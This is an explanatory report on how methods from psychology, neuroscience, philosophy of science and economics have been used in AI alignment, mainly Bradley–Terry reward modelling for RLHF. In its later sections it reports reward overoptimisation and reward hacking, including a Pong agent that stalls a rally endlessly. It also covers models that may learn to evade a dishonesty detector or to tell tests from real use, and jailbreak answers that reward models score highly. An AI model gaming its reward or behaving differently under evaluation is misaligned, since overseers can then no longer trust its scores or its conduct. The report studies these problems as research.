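# Which methods borrowed from other sciences have worked in AI alignment, and which have not

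## What does it mean to import a method, and how can one tell whether it worked?

*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines AI alignment as the field that looks for ways to make AI that does what people intend, causes no harm along the way, and stays under the control of the people responsible for it. AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the work into stopping AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt to, and designing systems that don't attempt them.

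Researchers have approached both problems largely with tools from older sciences, and funders want more of this work. The 60 projects that AISI announced in February 2026 span mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. They were chosen from more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the programme's total available funding had reached £27 million. AISI also sorts its open questions by discipline, so that an economist can go straight to the economics page. Whether earlier borrowings worked is therefore a practical question as well as a historical one.

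In this report, a method's home field is the science in which people developed and first tested it. A transfer is the use of that method on AI systems, with any necessary changes.

### How a language model works

Researchers apply most of the methods in this report to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each possible token (a word or a piece of one) comes next. To write a reply, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

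Nobody writes the rules the model follows to do this. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, developers build a neural network, which passes data through successive layers of simple connected units. A training algorithm then adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the model makes mistakes. The patterns a network learns build on one another. In a network for images, for example, early layers may detect edges and later layers may detect faces. Researchers call such a pattern a feature, meaning a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents internally.

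In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and, at each position, assigns a probability $p$ to the token that came next. The algorithm computes a penalty of $-\log p$ and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The penalty is about 0.7 when $p$ is one half and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. This process runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic used public internet text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

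The resulting model can continue any text, but it is not yet a helpful assistant, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. They may train it on examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards come from people's judgements of the answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks whose results can be checked, such as mathematics and computer code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone.

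Developers thus know the training procedure in full and know rather little about what it produced. What they can do is look at the numbers. When a trained model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, and such a list is an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which the layers communicate through a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the sum and adds its own output to it. In the notation that a 2026 review of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* sets out:

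$$x_0 = W_E\,t, \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{h \in H_i} h(x_i), \qquad x_{i+2} = x_{i+1} + m(x_{i+1})$$

Here $t$ stands for the input tokens, and the matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a list of numbers, $x_0$. The functions $h$ are attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. The function $m$ is a small network that works on each position separately. These two steps alternate through the model, and a last matrix, $W_U$, converts the final sum into a score for every possible next token.

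Two facts about this arrangement matter for almost every imported method. Because all the layers write into the same sum, the traces of many computations overlap in one list of numbers, and the researcher has no guide to separating them. The researcher can, however, read every number, overwrite any of them, and rerun the model from the same starting point as often as the budget allows, which is far more access and control than anyone has when studying living brains, markets or voters.

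### Formulas, procedures and words

"Importing a method" can mean different things. Sometimes it means borrowing a formal tool, either a set of equations or an algorithm. The penalty $-\log p$ is an example. Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 to study communication channels, and he used the same expression to measure the information in a message. Nothing in the formula depends on telephone lines, so it applies unchanged to next-token prediction. Shannon's success still shapes what people hope for from this kind of import. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* cites entropy, the average of $-\log p$, as the precedent for turning intuitive ideas about AI security into tractable mathematics.

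Another kind of import is an experimental procedure, a way of intervening on a system and observing what happens. Biologists breed mice with one known gene disabled and test treatments on them, because they know in advance what is wrong with the mice. Similarly, alignment researchers deliberately train a model to have a known flaw, then test whether their methods for finding flaws can detect it. They call such a model a model organism, a term borrowed from biology.

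Sometimes a field borrows only another science's vocabulary. The units in a neural network are called "neurons", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the biological inspiration as loose, and the name doesn't determine what to compute or measure. Much of what enthusiasts propose for alignment is similar. Nora Ammann's *List of fields/questions for interdisciplinary AI alignment research* runs from evolutionary biology through cybernetics to the history of political thought, and Ammann acknowledges that some entries are only broad gestures. One of the more developed suggestions is that alignment might only need to be reliable enough, since human language works well without any proof tying words to meanings. This idea could be fruitful, but it comes with no equation whose assumptions someone could check and no experiment that could prove it wrong.

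In practice, the three are usually imported together. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks for "framings and tools" in a single phrase, and a researcher who borrows an algorithm usually borrows the home field's way of talking about it as well. They are still worth distinguishing, because a field can adopt another's entire vocabulary without the formal result that made the vocabulary worth having.

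### Four tests

Whether an import "worked" depends on what one asks of it. Each of the cases faces the same four tests:

- Adoption: researchers use the method.
- Advantage: it beats simpler methods on a task. The simpler method is the baseline.
- Guarantee: what the method assures in its home field still holds.
- Use: its results change decisions about real models, for instance whether a company releases one, retrains it or restricts it.

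An invented case shows how these come apart. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose someone borrows this to estimate how many faults a language model has. Two teams search separately. One finds 40 faults, the other finds 50, and 20 faults appear on both lists. The second team has found half of what the first team found, so presumably it finds half of everything, and its 50 faults imply a total of 100:

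$$\hat{N} = \frac{40 \times 50}{20} = 100$$

Suppose also that the model is a model organism in which the experimenters planted exactly 150 faults. Counting the distinct faults on the two lists, the obvious baseline, gives 70. The borrowed estimate is closer to 150, so it passes on advantage, but it fails on guarantee. For fish in a lake, the estimate is about right on average if every fish is about equally easy to catch and the two catches are independent. Faults don't meet these conditions. Both teams find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, and using bigger teams may not fix this. The estimate could also be adopted without being used, if fifty laboratories printed it in their release documents but none ever held back a model because of it.

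None of the tests is enough alone. Adoption is the easiest to observe but probably the weakest evidence, since researchers take up methods for many reasons. A company can ignore a good method or act on a bad one, so use isn't conclusive either, even though it seems to matter most. A method can sometimes be worth using even if its guarantee fails. If the fish estimate reliably beats counting, a developer may still want it, as long as nobody reports the ecologists' error bars with it.

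### What philosophers of science have found

Philosophers of science have studied how equations and models move between disciplines, and their work gives some idea of what to expect. Much of it starts from Paul Humphreys, whose *Computational Models* (2002) proposed viewing the sciences as organised around computational methods that cross disciplinary lines. He called these methods computational templates. A template is an equation form or technique that modellers can apply to different subjects. They derive it from construction assumptions, and it comes with a correction set, which contains suggestions for repairing the assumptions they know or suspect to be false.

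The standard illustration began with fish in the Adriatic. The mathematician Vito Volterra wanted to explain why predatory species had increased towards the end of the First World War, when the war had curtailed fishing. A modern derivation needs four assumptions. Left alone, the prey $x$ grow at a rate proportional to their number, and the predators $y$ decline at a rate proportional to theirs. Each predator lowers the growth rate of the prey by a fixed amount, and each prey animal raises that of the predators by a fixed amount. Out come the Lotka–Volterra equations, with constants $a$, $b$, $c$ and $k$:

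$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (a - by)\,x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = (kx - c)\,y$$

The assumptions can be stated abstractly, as claims about two interacting quantities, without mentioning animals. Any pair of quantities that satisfies them will rise and fall in the same way. Humphreys (2019), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, therefore concludes that the justification for a transfer "ultimately rests on the satisfaction of the construction assumptions in the new domain". He is arguing against Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists extend their equations to new cases by a trained sense of resemblance that they can't fully explain. Humphreys grants that resemblance may suggest a transfer, but denies that it is the best justification for one when the assumptions can be checked.

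His example of what goes wrong otherwise is a model of a growing network, in which each new node links to an existing node with a probability proportional to the number of links that node already has. The number of links per node then follows a power law, with a few nodes having very many links and most having few. Sidney Redner tested the assumption directly on more than a million citations in the journal *Physical Review*, and it held for papers with up to a hundred citations. Others have applied the same model to the World Wide Web, where Humphreys found no conclusive evidence for the assumption. Their evidence was a power law, which other processes can also produce. A match between a model's output and the data is therefore weak evidence that the borrowed account of how the data arose is true.

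A borrowed method should work in alignment where someone can show that its assumptions hold for neural networks, and a plausible-looking result is no substitute for showing this. Humphreys adds that experimental skill, unlike formal knowledge, seems hardly to transfer in modern science. Robert Hooke could move between physics and biology, but a first-rate experimental physicist today would find it extremely hard to become a first-rate experimental biologist. If the same is true of alignment, formal tools should transfer to it better than experimental procedures. There is some reason to doubt that it is, because intervening on a neural network takes a few lines of code and doesn't require laboratory skills such as keeping tissue alive.

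*Model templates within and between disciplines* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2016) examines what gets left behind when a model moves between disciplines, using the Ising model as its example. This model, which dates from 1925, represents a magnet as a grid of tiny arrows that point up or down, each interacting only with its nearest neighbours. At a critical temperature, the material loses its magnetism. The model is extremely crude, yet it matches experiments on real magnets and, with the symbols reinterpreted, on fluids too. Physicists eventually explained why using the renormalization group, a set of techniques that repeatedly average away small-scale detail. Systems that end up at the same fixed point under this treatment behave identically near their critical points, so physicists can say which details don't matter within that class of systems.

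Researchers then applied the model to the social sciences. In one version, the up and down arrows represent members of two ethnic groups in a city, and temperature represents tolerance. Below a critical level of tolerance, the groups segregate completely. In another, the arrows represent managers with positive, neutral or negative expectations about the economy, and at one strength of mutual influence the model reproduces the swings in survey data. But there is no renormalization argument for cities or managers. It isn't clear what would correspond to magnetisation or specific heat, so a modeller has no grounds for deciding which facts about people to leave out. Knuuttila and Loettgers judge that the segregation model mostly reproduced the herding its makers had assumed.

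Knuuttila and Loettgers explain the model's spread by arguing that other fields borrow a "model template", a mathematical structure together with a general idea. Here the idea is that units which influence their neighbours will form clusters and can flip abruptly from one state to another. This idea can attract people in other fields to the mathematics whether or not the original justification also transfers. For alignment, this predicts that some imported methods will score well on adoption because their central idea is appealing, but poorly on guarantee because the theory that supported them did not transfer. Knuuttila and Loettgers think a transferred model can still gain new support in its new field if someone supplies it.

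Houkes and Zwart (2012), in *Transfer and templates in scientific modeling*, ask what the borrower wants the method for. They follow the competition version of the Lotka–Volterra equations from ecology into the study of how new technologies displace old ones, as ballpoint pens displaced fountain pens. Some researchers translated the equations term by term, treating a technology like a yeast culture and market saturation like the limit an environment sets on growth, and looked for the same curves that ecologists see. This is conformist transfer. These researchers also translated the ecologists' caveats. The equations assume a stable environment, so the researchers noted that their version assumes a market of fixed size.

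The economists Saviotti and Mani used the same equations for a new purpose. They began with a detailed model of firms, including obsolescence and learning by doing, then added the ecological equations to study how the variety of technologies relates to the strength of different kinds of competition. Their result has no obvious counterpart in ecology. Houkes and Zwart call this creative transfer. Saviotti and Mani could not use ecology to determine when their result would hold, so they had to work out the conditions themselves. The prediction is that a method's existing checks and warnings will still apply when it is used for its old purpose, but people who use it for a new purpose will need new ones and will run into trouble if they keep relying on the old ones.

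All three accounts concern what justifies a transfer, which is partly separate from what causes one. In the survey *Model Transfer in Science*, Herfeld notes that scientists also borrow out of opportunism, to imitate success elsewhere, or because they have no comparable alternative. The habits of the receiving field matter too. Economists have been readier to accept outside models that fit their existing commitments, such as the concept of equilibrium. Biologists who took game theory from economics kept reworking it, and over time replaced notions such as players and payoffs with their own constructions. An import may therefore catch on because it suits the people already in the field, which is another reason not to treat adoption as strong evidence that the method worked.

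These philosophers mostly studied equations for things like fish, magnets and pens. Applying their conclusions to alignment research is itself a transfer between fields, and nobody has checked whether its assumptions hold.

### Five candidate predictors

The predictors below come before any of the evidence, so that the cases have a chance to contradict them.

1. The method's assumptions hold for neural networks. This is Humphreys's condition. The fish estimate fails it, because faults differ in how easy they are to find.
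2. Researchers can check the results against a known answer or a baseline. Redner could look at how citations actually accumulated; the people who fitted a power law to the web had only the power law. In alignment, a model organism can supply the known answer, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.
3. The method does the same job as at home. Houkes and Zwart's conformist transfers meet this condition and their creative ones do not.
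4. The method's known caveats travel with it. The correction set and the supporting theory should arrive along with the equations, and people should act on them.
5. The system under study does not adapt to the method.

According to Houkes and Zwart, a method still used for its original purpose tends to keep its original caveats too, so it may be hard to tell which of these two predictors explains the result in a given case.

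The last predictor, whether the subject changes in response to being studied, does not come from the philosophical literature above. A magnet does not change its behaviour because a physicist has a theory of it, but the question comes up constantly for AI systems, in at least two ways. Developers may train a model against a measurement, for example by rewarding it whenever a dishonesty detector does not trigger. Training can then remove the dishonesty, or it can remove whatever the detector was picking up and leave the dishonesty in place. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 found that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. The effects on behaviour had so far been modest, but Anthropic considered the trend worth watching closely. Many methods from the natural sciences never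 had to allow for a subject that responds to being studied. Economics and the parts of computer science that deal with adversaries did, which might give their methods an advantage on this point.

### The choice of cases

The evidence comes from seven imported methods: paired-comparison models from psychology, sparse coding from neuroscience, decoding and lesion methods also from neuroscience, causal mediation analysis from statistics, mechanism design from economics, interactive proofs from complexity theory, and formal verification from software engineering. Each has a long enough published record to judge, and their results are mixed, so comparing them can show what failure looks like as well as success.

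Choosing well-documented cases favors successes, because a researcher who tries a borrowed method for three months and gets nothing out of it will often not write a paper. Herfeld notes that the philosophical literature has likewise dealt mostly with successful transfers and has no systematic account of the obstacles. The share of successes among the seven cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often borrowing works. Comparing the cases with one another is safer, but seven are too few to separate five overlapping predictors with any confidence. At best, they can cast doubt on one or two of the predictors. Alignment researchers also disagree about how to choose methods in the first place, but that is a separate question.

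## Did paired-comparison models from psychology teach machines what people prefer?

To train a language model to give good answers, developers need a way to tell the training algorithm which answers are good. Most people can read two answers and pick the one they like better, but few can say whether an answer deserves 6.2 or 6.8 out of ten, and any two who try will probably use the numbers differently. Psychologists worked out in the 1920s how to turn choices between pairs into a numerical scale. Developers now use a version of that method to train a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score answers. They then use its scores to train the language model.

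### From handwriting to a formula

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. He made use of people's inconsistency. Someone who compares the same two specimens many times will sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other, and the more lopsided the choices, the further apart the specimens must be on that person's scale. In Thurstone's account, each look at a specimen produces a slightly different impression, and he spaced the scale so that the impressions of any one specimen follow a bell curve. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the centres of two such curves, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ their spreads, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two impressions, then

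$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

where $x_{12}$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the proportion of choices for the first specimen. If $\rho$ can differ from pair to pair, there are always more unknowns than equations, so Thurstone listed ways to simplify. His simplest version treats the impressions as uncorrelated and equally spread. He recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling".

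In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that AI developers use. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s as a way of ranking players in tournaments. Each item gets a score $r$, and

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If people prefer A to B 75% of the time, the odds are three to one, so the gap between the two scores is $r_A - r_B = \ln 3$, or about 1.10. The predictions depend only on gaps, so adding five to every score doesn't change them. Chess's Elo ratings use the same formula in different units, and a gap of 1.10 is about 191 Elo points.

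Data can contradict the model. Suppose people also prefer B to C 75% of the time. The gap between A and C must then be 2.20, so 90% should choose A over C. If only 60% do, no set of scores fits. (Thurstone's bell curves give 91%, so the choice of curve hardly matters here.) Looking back in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone singled out these checks of internal consistency, which a scale with a purely subjective unit would otherwise lack. He also designed *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* as a severe test of the law.

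### Backflips and chatbots

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the Bradley–Terry model to train neural networks on much harder tasks than earlier researchers had attempted with human feedback. People watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip that better fitted a short description of the task. A neural network learned to assign a reward to each moment, and a clip's score was the total of its rewards. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent, the program controlling the robot or playing the game, to collect as much of this predicted reward as possible.

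The tasks had built-in reward functions, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to check the result. With 700 comparisons per task, agents nearly matched ones trained on the true reward across eight robot tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the driving game Enduro it beat an agent trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function. As a baseline, they trained the network on the true numerical score of each clip instead of on comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, but neither method was consistently ahead on Atari.

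OpenAI then applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to act as labellers. The labellers first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For some 33,000 prompts, labellers then ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. The researchers trained a reward model on the pairs, with this penalty for each:

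$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_w - r_l))}$$

Here $r_w$ is the score of the answer the labeller preferred and $r_l$ is the score of the other one. As in pretraining, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the reward model scores A 1.10 higher than B, the penalty is 0.29 when a labeller picks A and 1.39 when a labeller picks B. When 75% of labellers pick A, a gap of 1.10 gives the lowest average penalty, so training recovers the Bradley–Terry score.

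Thurstone's method assigns values only to the items that people have compared, whereas a reward model is a neural network that takes text as input and can score any answer, including answers unlike any that a labeller has seen. Reinforcement learning requires scores for these unfamiliar answers, but relying on them causes much of the later trouble.

Finally, the researchers used the scores as rewards to train the language model, and called the result InstructGPT. Labellers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. InstructGPT also won about 73% of the time against the model that had only imitated the labellers' written answers, which is a more demanding baseline. Labellers even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3. These figures partly measure how well the model pleases the sort of people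 who trained it, though a separate group who had supplied no training data gave similar verdicts. Other measures depended less on taste. On tasks where the prompt contained all the necessary information, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, but it did no better on tests of social bias.

### Which assumptions hold for long answers

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that items differ along one scale of value, that judgements are independent and stable over time, and that errors all follow the same curve. None of these assumptions clearly holds when a tired contractor compares two 500-word answers about tax law.

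A single scale is the hardest to defend. Thurstone's first requirement was that the experimenter specify which attribute people are to compare. Answers from a chatbot differ in accuracy, tone, safety and length all at once, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, lists the compression of all these into one number among the model's limitations. Preferences can even run in a circle when different attributes decide different comparisons, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out. Imagine someone who always picks the answer that wins on two out of three qualities:

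| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Answer B | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Answer C | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

A person might always prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. A paired-comparison model fitted to these choices scores all three options equally, so it gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being chosen, even though the person always makes the same choice. Labellers who rank several answers at once, as OpenAI's did, can't report circular preferences like these even if they have them.

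The assumption that comparisons are independent fails too, but developers can work around it. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, all from one person on one occasion. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together and treated each as separate evidence, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They prevented this by processing each prompt's pairs together.

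The model's assumption about errors could also be fixed. In the formula, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between two options grows, but people press the wrong button at some constant rate however obvious the choice. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Humphreys's correction sets are supposed to supply this kind of fix.

The model's success in psychology is misleading in one respect. Thurstone only wanted to know how excellent the handwriting seemed to people, but a developer usually also wants the answer to be correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that labellers may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and the practitioners' guide warns that longer answers tend to score higher. If all the labellers share such a bias, no statistical check on the comparisons can distinguish it from a shared preference.

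Reward models fitted to paired comparisons predict people's choices reasonably well. At OpenAI, they predicted a labeller's choice roughly as well as another labeller would have. Labellers there agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate experiment, reward models predicted the choices of labellers from the groups whose comparisons they were trained on 72% of the time, and of labellers from a group left out of training 70% of the time.

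### What the score means when people disagree

Thurstone's law was for a single observer. He thought it could extend to a group, as long as its members were not split into camps that liked or disliked particular features of the specimen. People who compare chatbot answers often are split this way, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the fitted reward represents when they are. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeller's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller is. They proved that with unlimited data, and with every pair compared equally often, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each answer by the average probability that it beats another answer.

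Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The share of labellers who prefer the row's answer to the column's is then:

| | over A | over B | over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted rewards are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. A model trained on these rewards will learn to give answer B, although the same majority prefers A to both B and C. The reward model also predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but the actual figure is 40%. Collecting more comparisons won't change this.

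There is a case for B, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% rank A last, and a committee might well choose the Borda count on purpose. But a developer who fits a reward model hasn't chosen the Borda count, and may not know that a voting rule is involved. The outcome also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C in the pool, the only comparison would be between A and B, and A would come out ahead by $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41. For a chatbot, the pool is whatever answers the developer's models happened to produce.

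Labellers can also gain by lying. If the 60% pretend to rank the answers A, C, B, the averages become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and the majority gets its favourite. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards false rankings like this. Hired contractors have little reason to lie, but people who care about what a widely used chatbot says on a political question might do so.

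Strict majority rule would have problems too. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Comparisons record that preference, but they don't show that it matters little to the majority while the information matters a lot to the other students, so the reward model learns to leave the grant out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. But they also found that if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the fitted rewards rank the answers correctly.

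They then looked for the problem in a set of real comparisons that Anthropic had released. Labellers had judged half the pairs by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, and the reward model had no information about which instruction applied. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness pairs did so 52% of the time, one trained only on the harmlessness pairs 4%, and one trained on everything 25%. To reduce this, the researchers built reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer, so that a developer can penalise answers whose range includes very low scores. The best version cut the rate from 25% to 13% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68%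 to 66%. The researchers did not train chatbots with any of these reward models.

Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, have worked on these problems for much longer than AI researchers have. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should draw on this theory when deciding whose feedback to collect and how to combine it, rather than accept whatever rule their loss function implies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites their paper, among others, for the finding that standard reward learning can behave like "a hidden social welfare function" and break natural rules for combining rankings. The survey adds that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

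Some researchers have proposed dropping the single score. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes methods that treat training as a game, in which a model learns to produce answers that people prefer to a rival's. In the 60/40 case, such a method settles on A, which a majority prefers to either alternative. In the circular case, it mixes all three answers. There is little public sign that a leading developer has adopted these methods or a deliberately chosen voting rule for its main training. Research papers in 2026 still describe Bradley–Terry as the standard choice.

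### When the score becomes a target

Handwriting doesn't change when a psychologist scores it, but a developer uses the scores to train a model to give answers that score as high as possible. In Houkes and Zwart's terms, fitting the scores is a conformist transfer, and training a model to maximize them is a creative one. Psychologists had never used their scales this way and had no warnings to pass on about it.

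Every reward model makes errors, and the highest-scoring answers are disproportionately ones whose scores those errors inflate. If true quality and error both followed bell curves of equal width, half of a top answer's advantage in score would be error, but choosing higher-scoring answers would still produce better ones. True quality can fall when the errors are worse among extreme answers, as one would expect wherever the reward model scores text unlike anything the labellers compared. The score then keeps rising while true quality levels off or declines, which researchers call reward overoptimisation.

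Christiano and colleagues had already seen it in 2017. When they collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally endlessly. Their solution was to go on asking people for comparisons as the agent changed. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

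Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the same probability before reinforcement learning began, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point.

In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect systematically. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised against those. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports their finding that gold reward at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence, then falls. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger reward models did better,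 while the size of the model being optimised made little difference across the two sizes tested.

Aouad and colleagues asked how much further a developer can go with more comparisons. Their theoretical argument is fairly simple. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers, and nobody learns anything about an answer that was never in a comparison. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of $n$ answers exceeds the average by roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations, which grows extremely slowly. So however cleverly anyone fits the reward model, the achievable gain is at most about

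$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K, \ln(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, and $p$ the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. This also gives a rule for when to stop: $K$ should grow in step with $\ln(pM)$.

They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on $M$ comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-weight gold model, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts, they took the answer the reward model scored highest out of up to 8,192 and looked up its gold reward. For the smallest reward model, the best achievable gold reward closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ ($R^2 = 0.992$, where 1 is a perfect fit), while a straight line in $M$ had an $R^2$ of 0.571. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only about 40%, and doubling it from its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

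The exact formula is less certain than the slowness. Plain $\ln M$ fitted the smallest model's results about equally well, and slightly better when the researchers added Bradley–Terry noise to the choices. As in the 2023 work, the researchers used a gold reward model in place of people throughout, and their main tests selected among existing answers instead of training a language model. Human judgement may have flaws that the gold model lacks, so real training could go worse than these curves suggest.

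None of the known remedies removes the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends training several reward models and distrusting answers on which they disagree, which helps only when they don't share the same error. Retraining on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but with diminishing gains, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that found the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. It also reports that reward models with greater reasoning ability are not necessarily harder to exploit. Direct preference optimisation shows the same rise and fall. There is a theoretical reason to expect this: as Aouad and colleagues note, a stand-in for the true reward is completely safe to optimise only in trivial cases or if it ranks all possible behaviour exactly as the true reward would.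 (Whether models come to seek reward for its own sake is a different question, which belongs with mechanism design.)

### How the method does on the four tests

Paired-comparison models have been very widely adopted in AI. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes Bradley–Terry as still the most common basis for reward models in 2026. Its share of training at the leading labs has probably shrunk, since verifiable rewards now cover much of the training in mathematics and code, but the labs publish too little about their recent models for outsiders to tell by how much. Comparisons remain the natural choice for tasks where people can recognise a good answer but no program can check it.

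The method also passes the test of whether it works better than the alternatives. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the model that had only imitated labellers is good evidence, and so is the robot experiment, in which the system learned more from comparisons than from true numerical scores.

Paired-comparison models don't guarantee that a score reflects what people prefer, for two reasons. First, when the group is divided, the score no longer measures anyone's preference and becomes the result of a vote that nobody chose to hold. Thurstone warned about divided groups in 1927, but the warning was largely ignored. Second, once a model is trained to raise the score, a high score is no longer reliable evidence of a good answer. The psychology literature included no warning about this second problem.

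Paired-comparison models clearly pass the test of use. Developers use their scores to train AI models, and OpenAI also used the scores to choose which version of its imitation-trained model to keep. Because the scores shape the model, the failed guarantee is more serious than it would be for a measurement that is only recorded, and developers who use reward models also limit how far training can optimize against them.

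## Did sparse coding from neuroscience recover the concepts a model uses?

A reward model scores an answer without information about how the language model arrived at it, so an answer that flatters the reader can score as well as one that follows from the facts. To tell such cases apart, researchers want to separate the concepts that overlap in the language model's activations. Sparse coding, a method from neuroscience, describes each item in a large collection as a sum of a few parts, drawn from a long list that an algorithm learns from the collection.

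### Photographs of the American northwest

The method became famous for explaining cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals. Each "simple cell" there responds to a small part of the visual field, and mainly to edges of a particular angle and width. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether such cells might reflect an efficient way to describe natural scenes. They took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest and described each patch $I$ as a weighted sum of small patterns of light and dark:

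$$I(x,y) \approx \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The patterns $\phi_i$ are the same for every patch, while the weights $a_i$ change from patch to patch. An algorithm started with 192 random patterns and adjusted them to reduce

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the error in the description. The second is a penalty for spreading the description over many patterns, and $\lambda$ sets its importance. One choice was $S(x) = \log(1+x^2)$. With $\sigma = 1$, the values of $S$ add up to 1.39 for two weights of 1, but only 1.10 for a single weight of $\sqrt{2}$, which has the same sum of squares.

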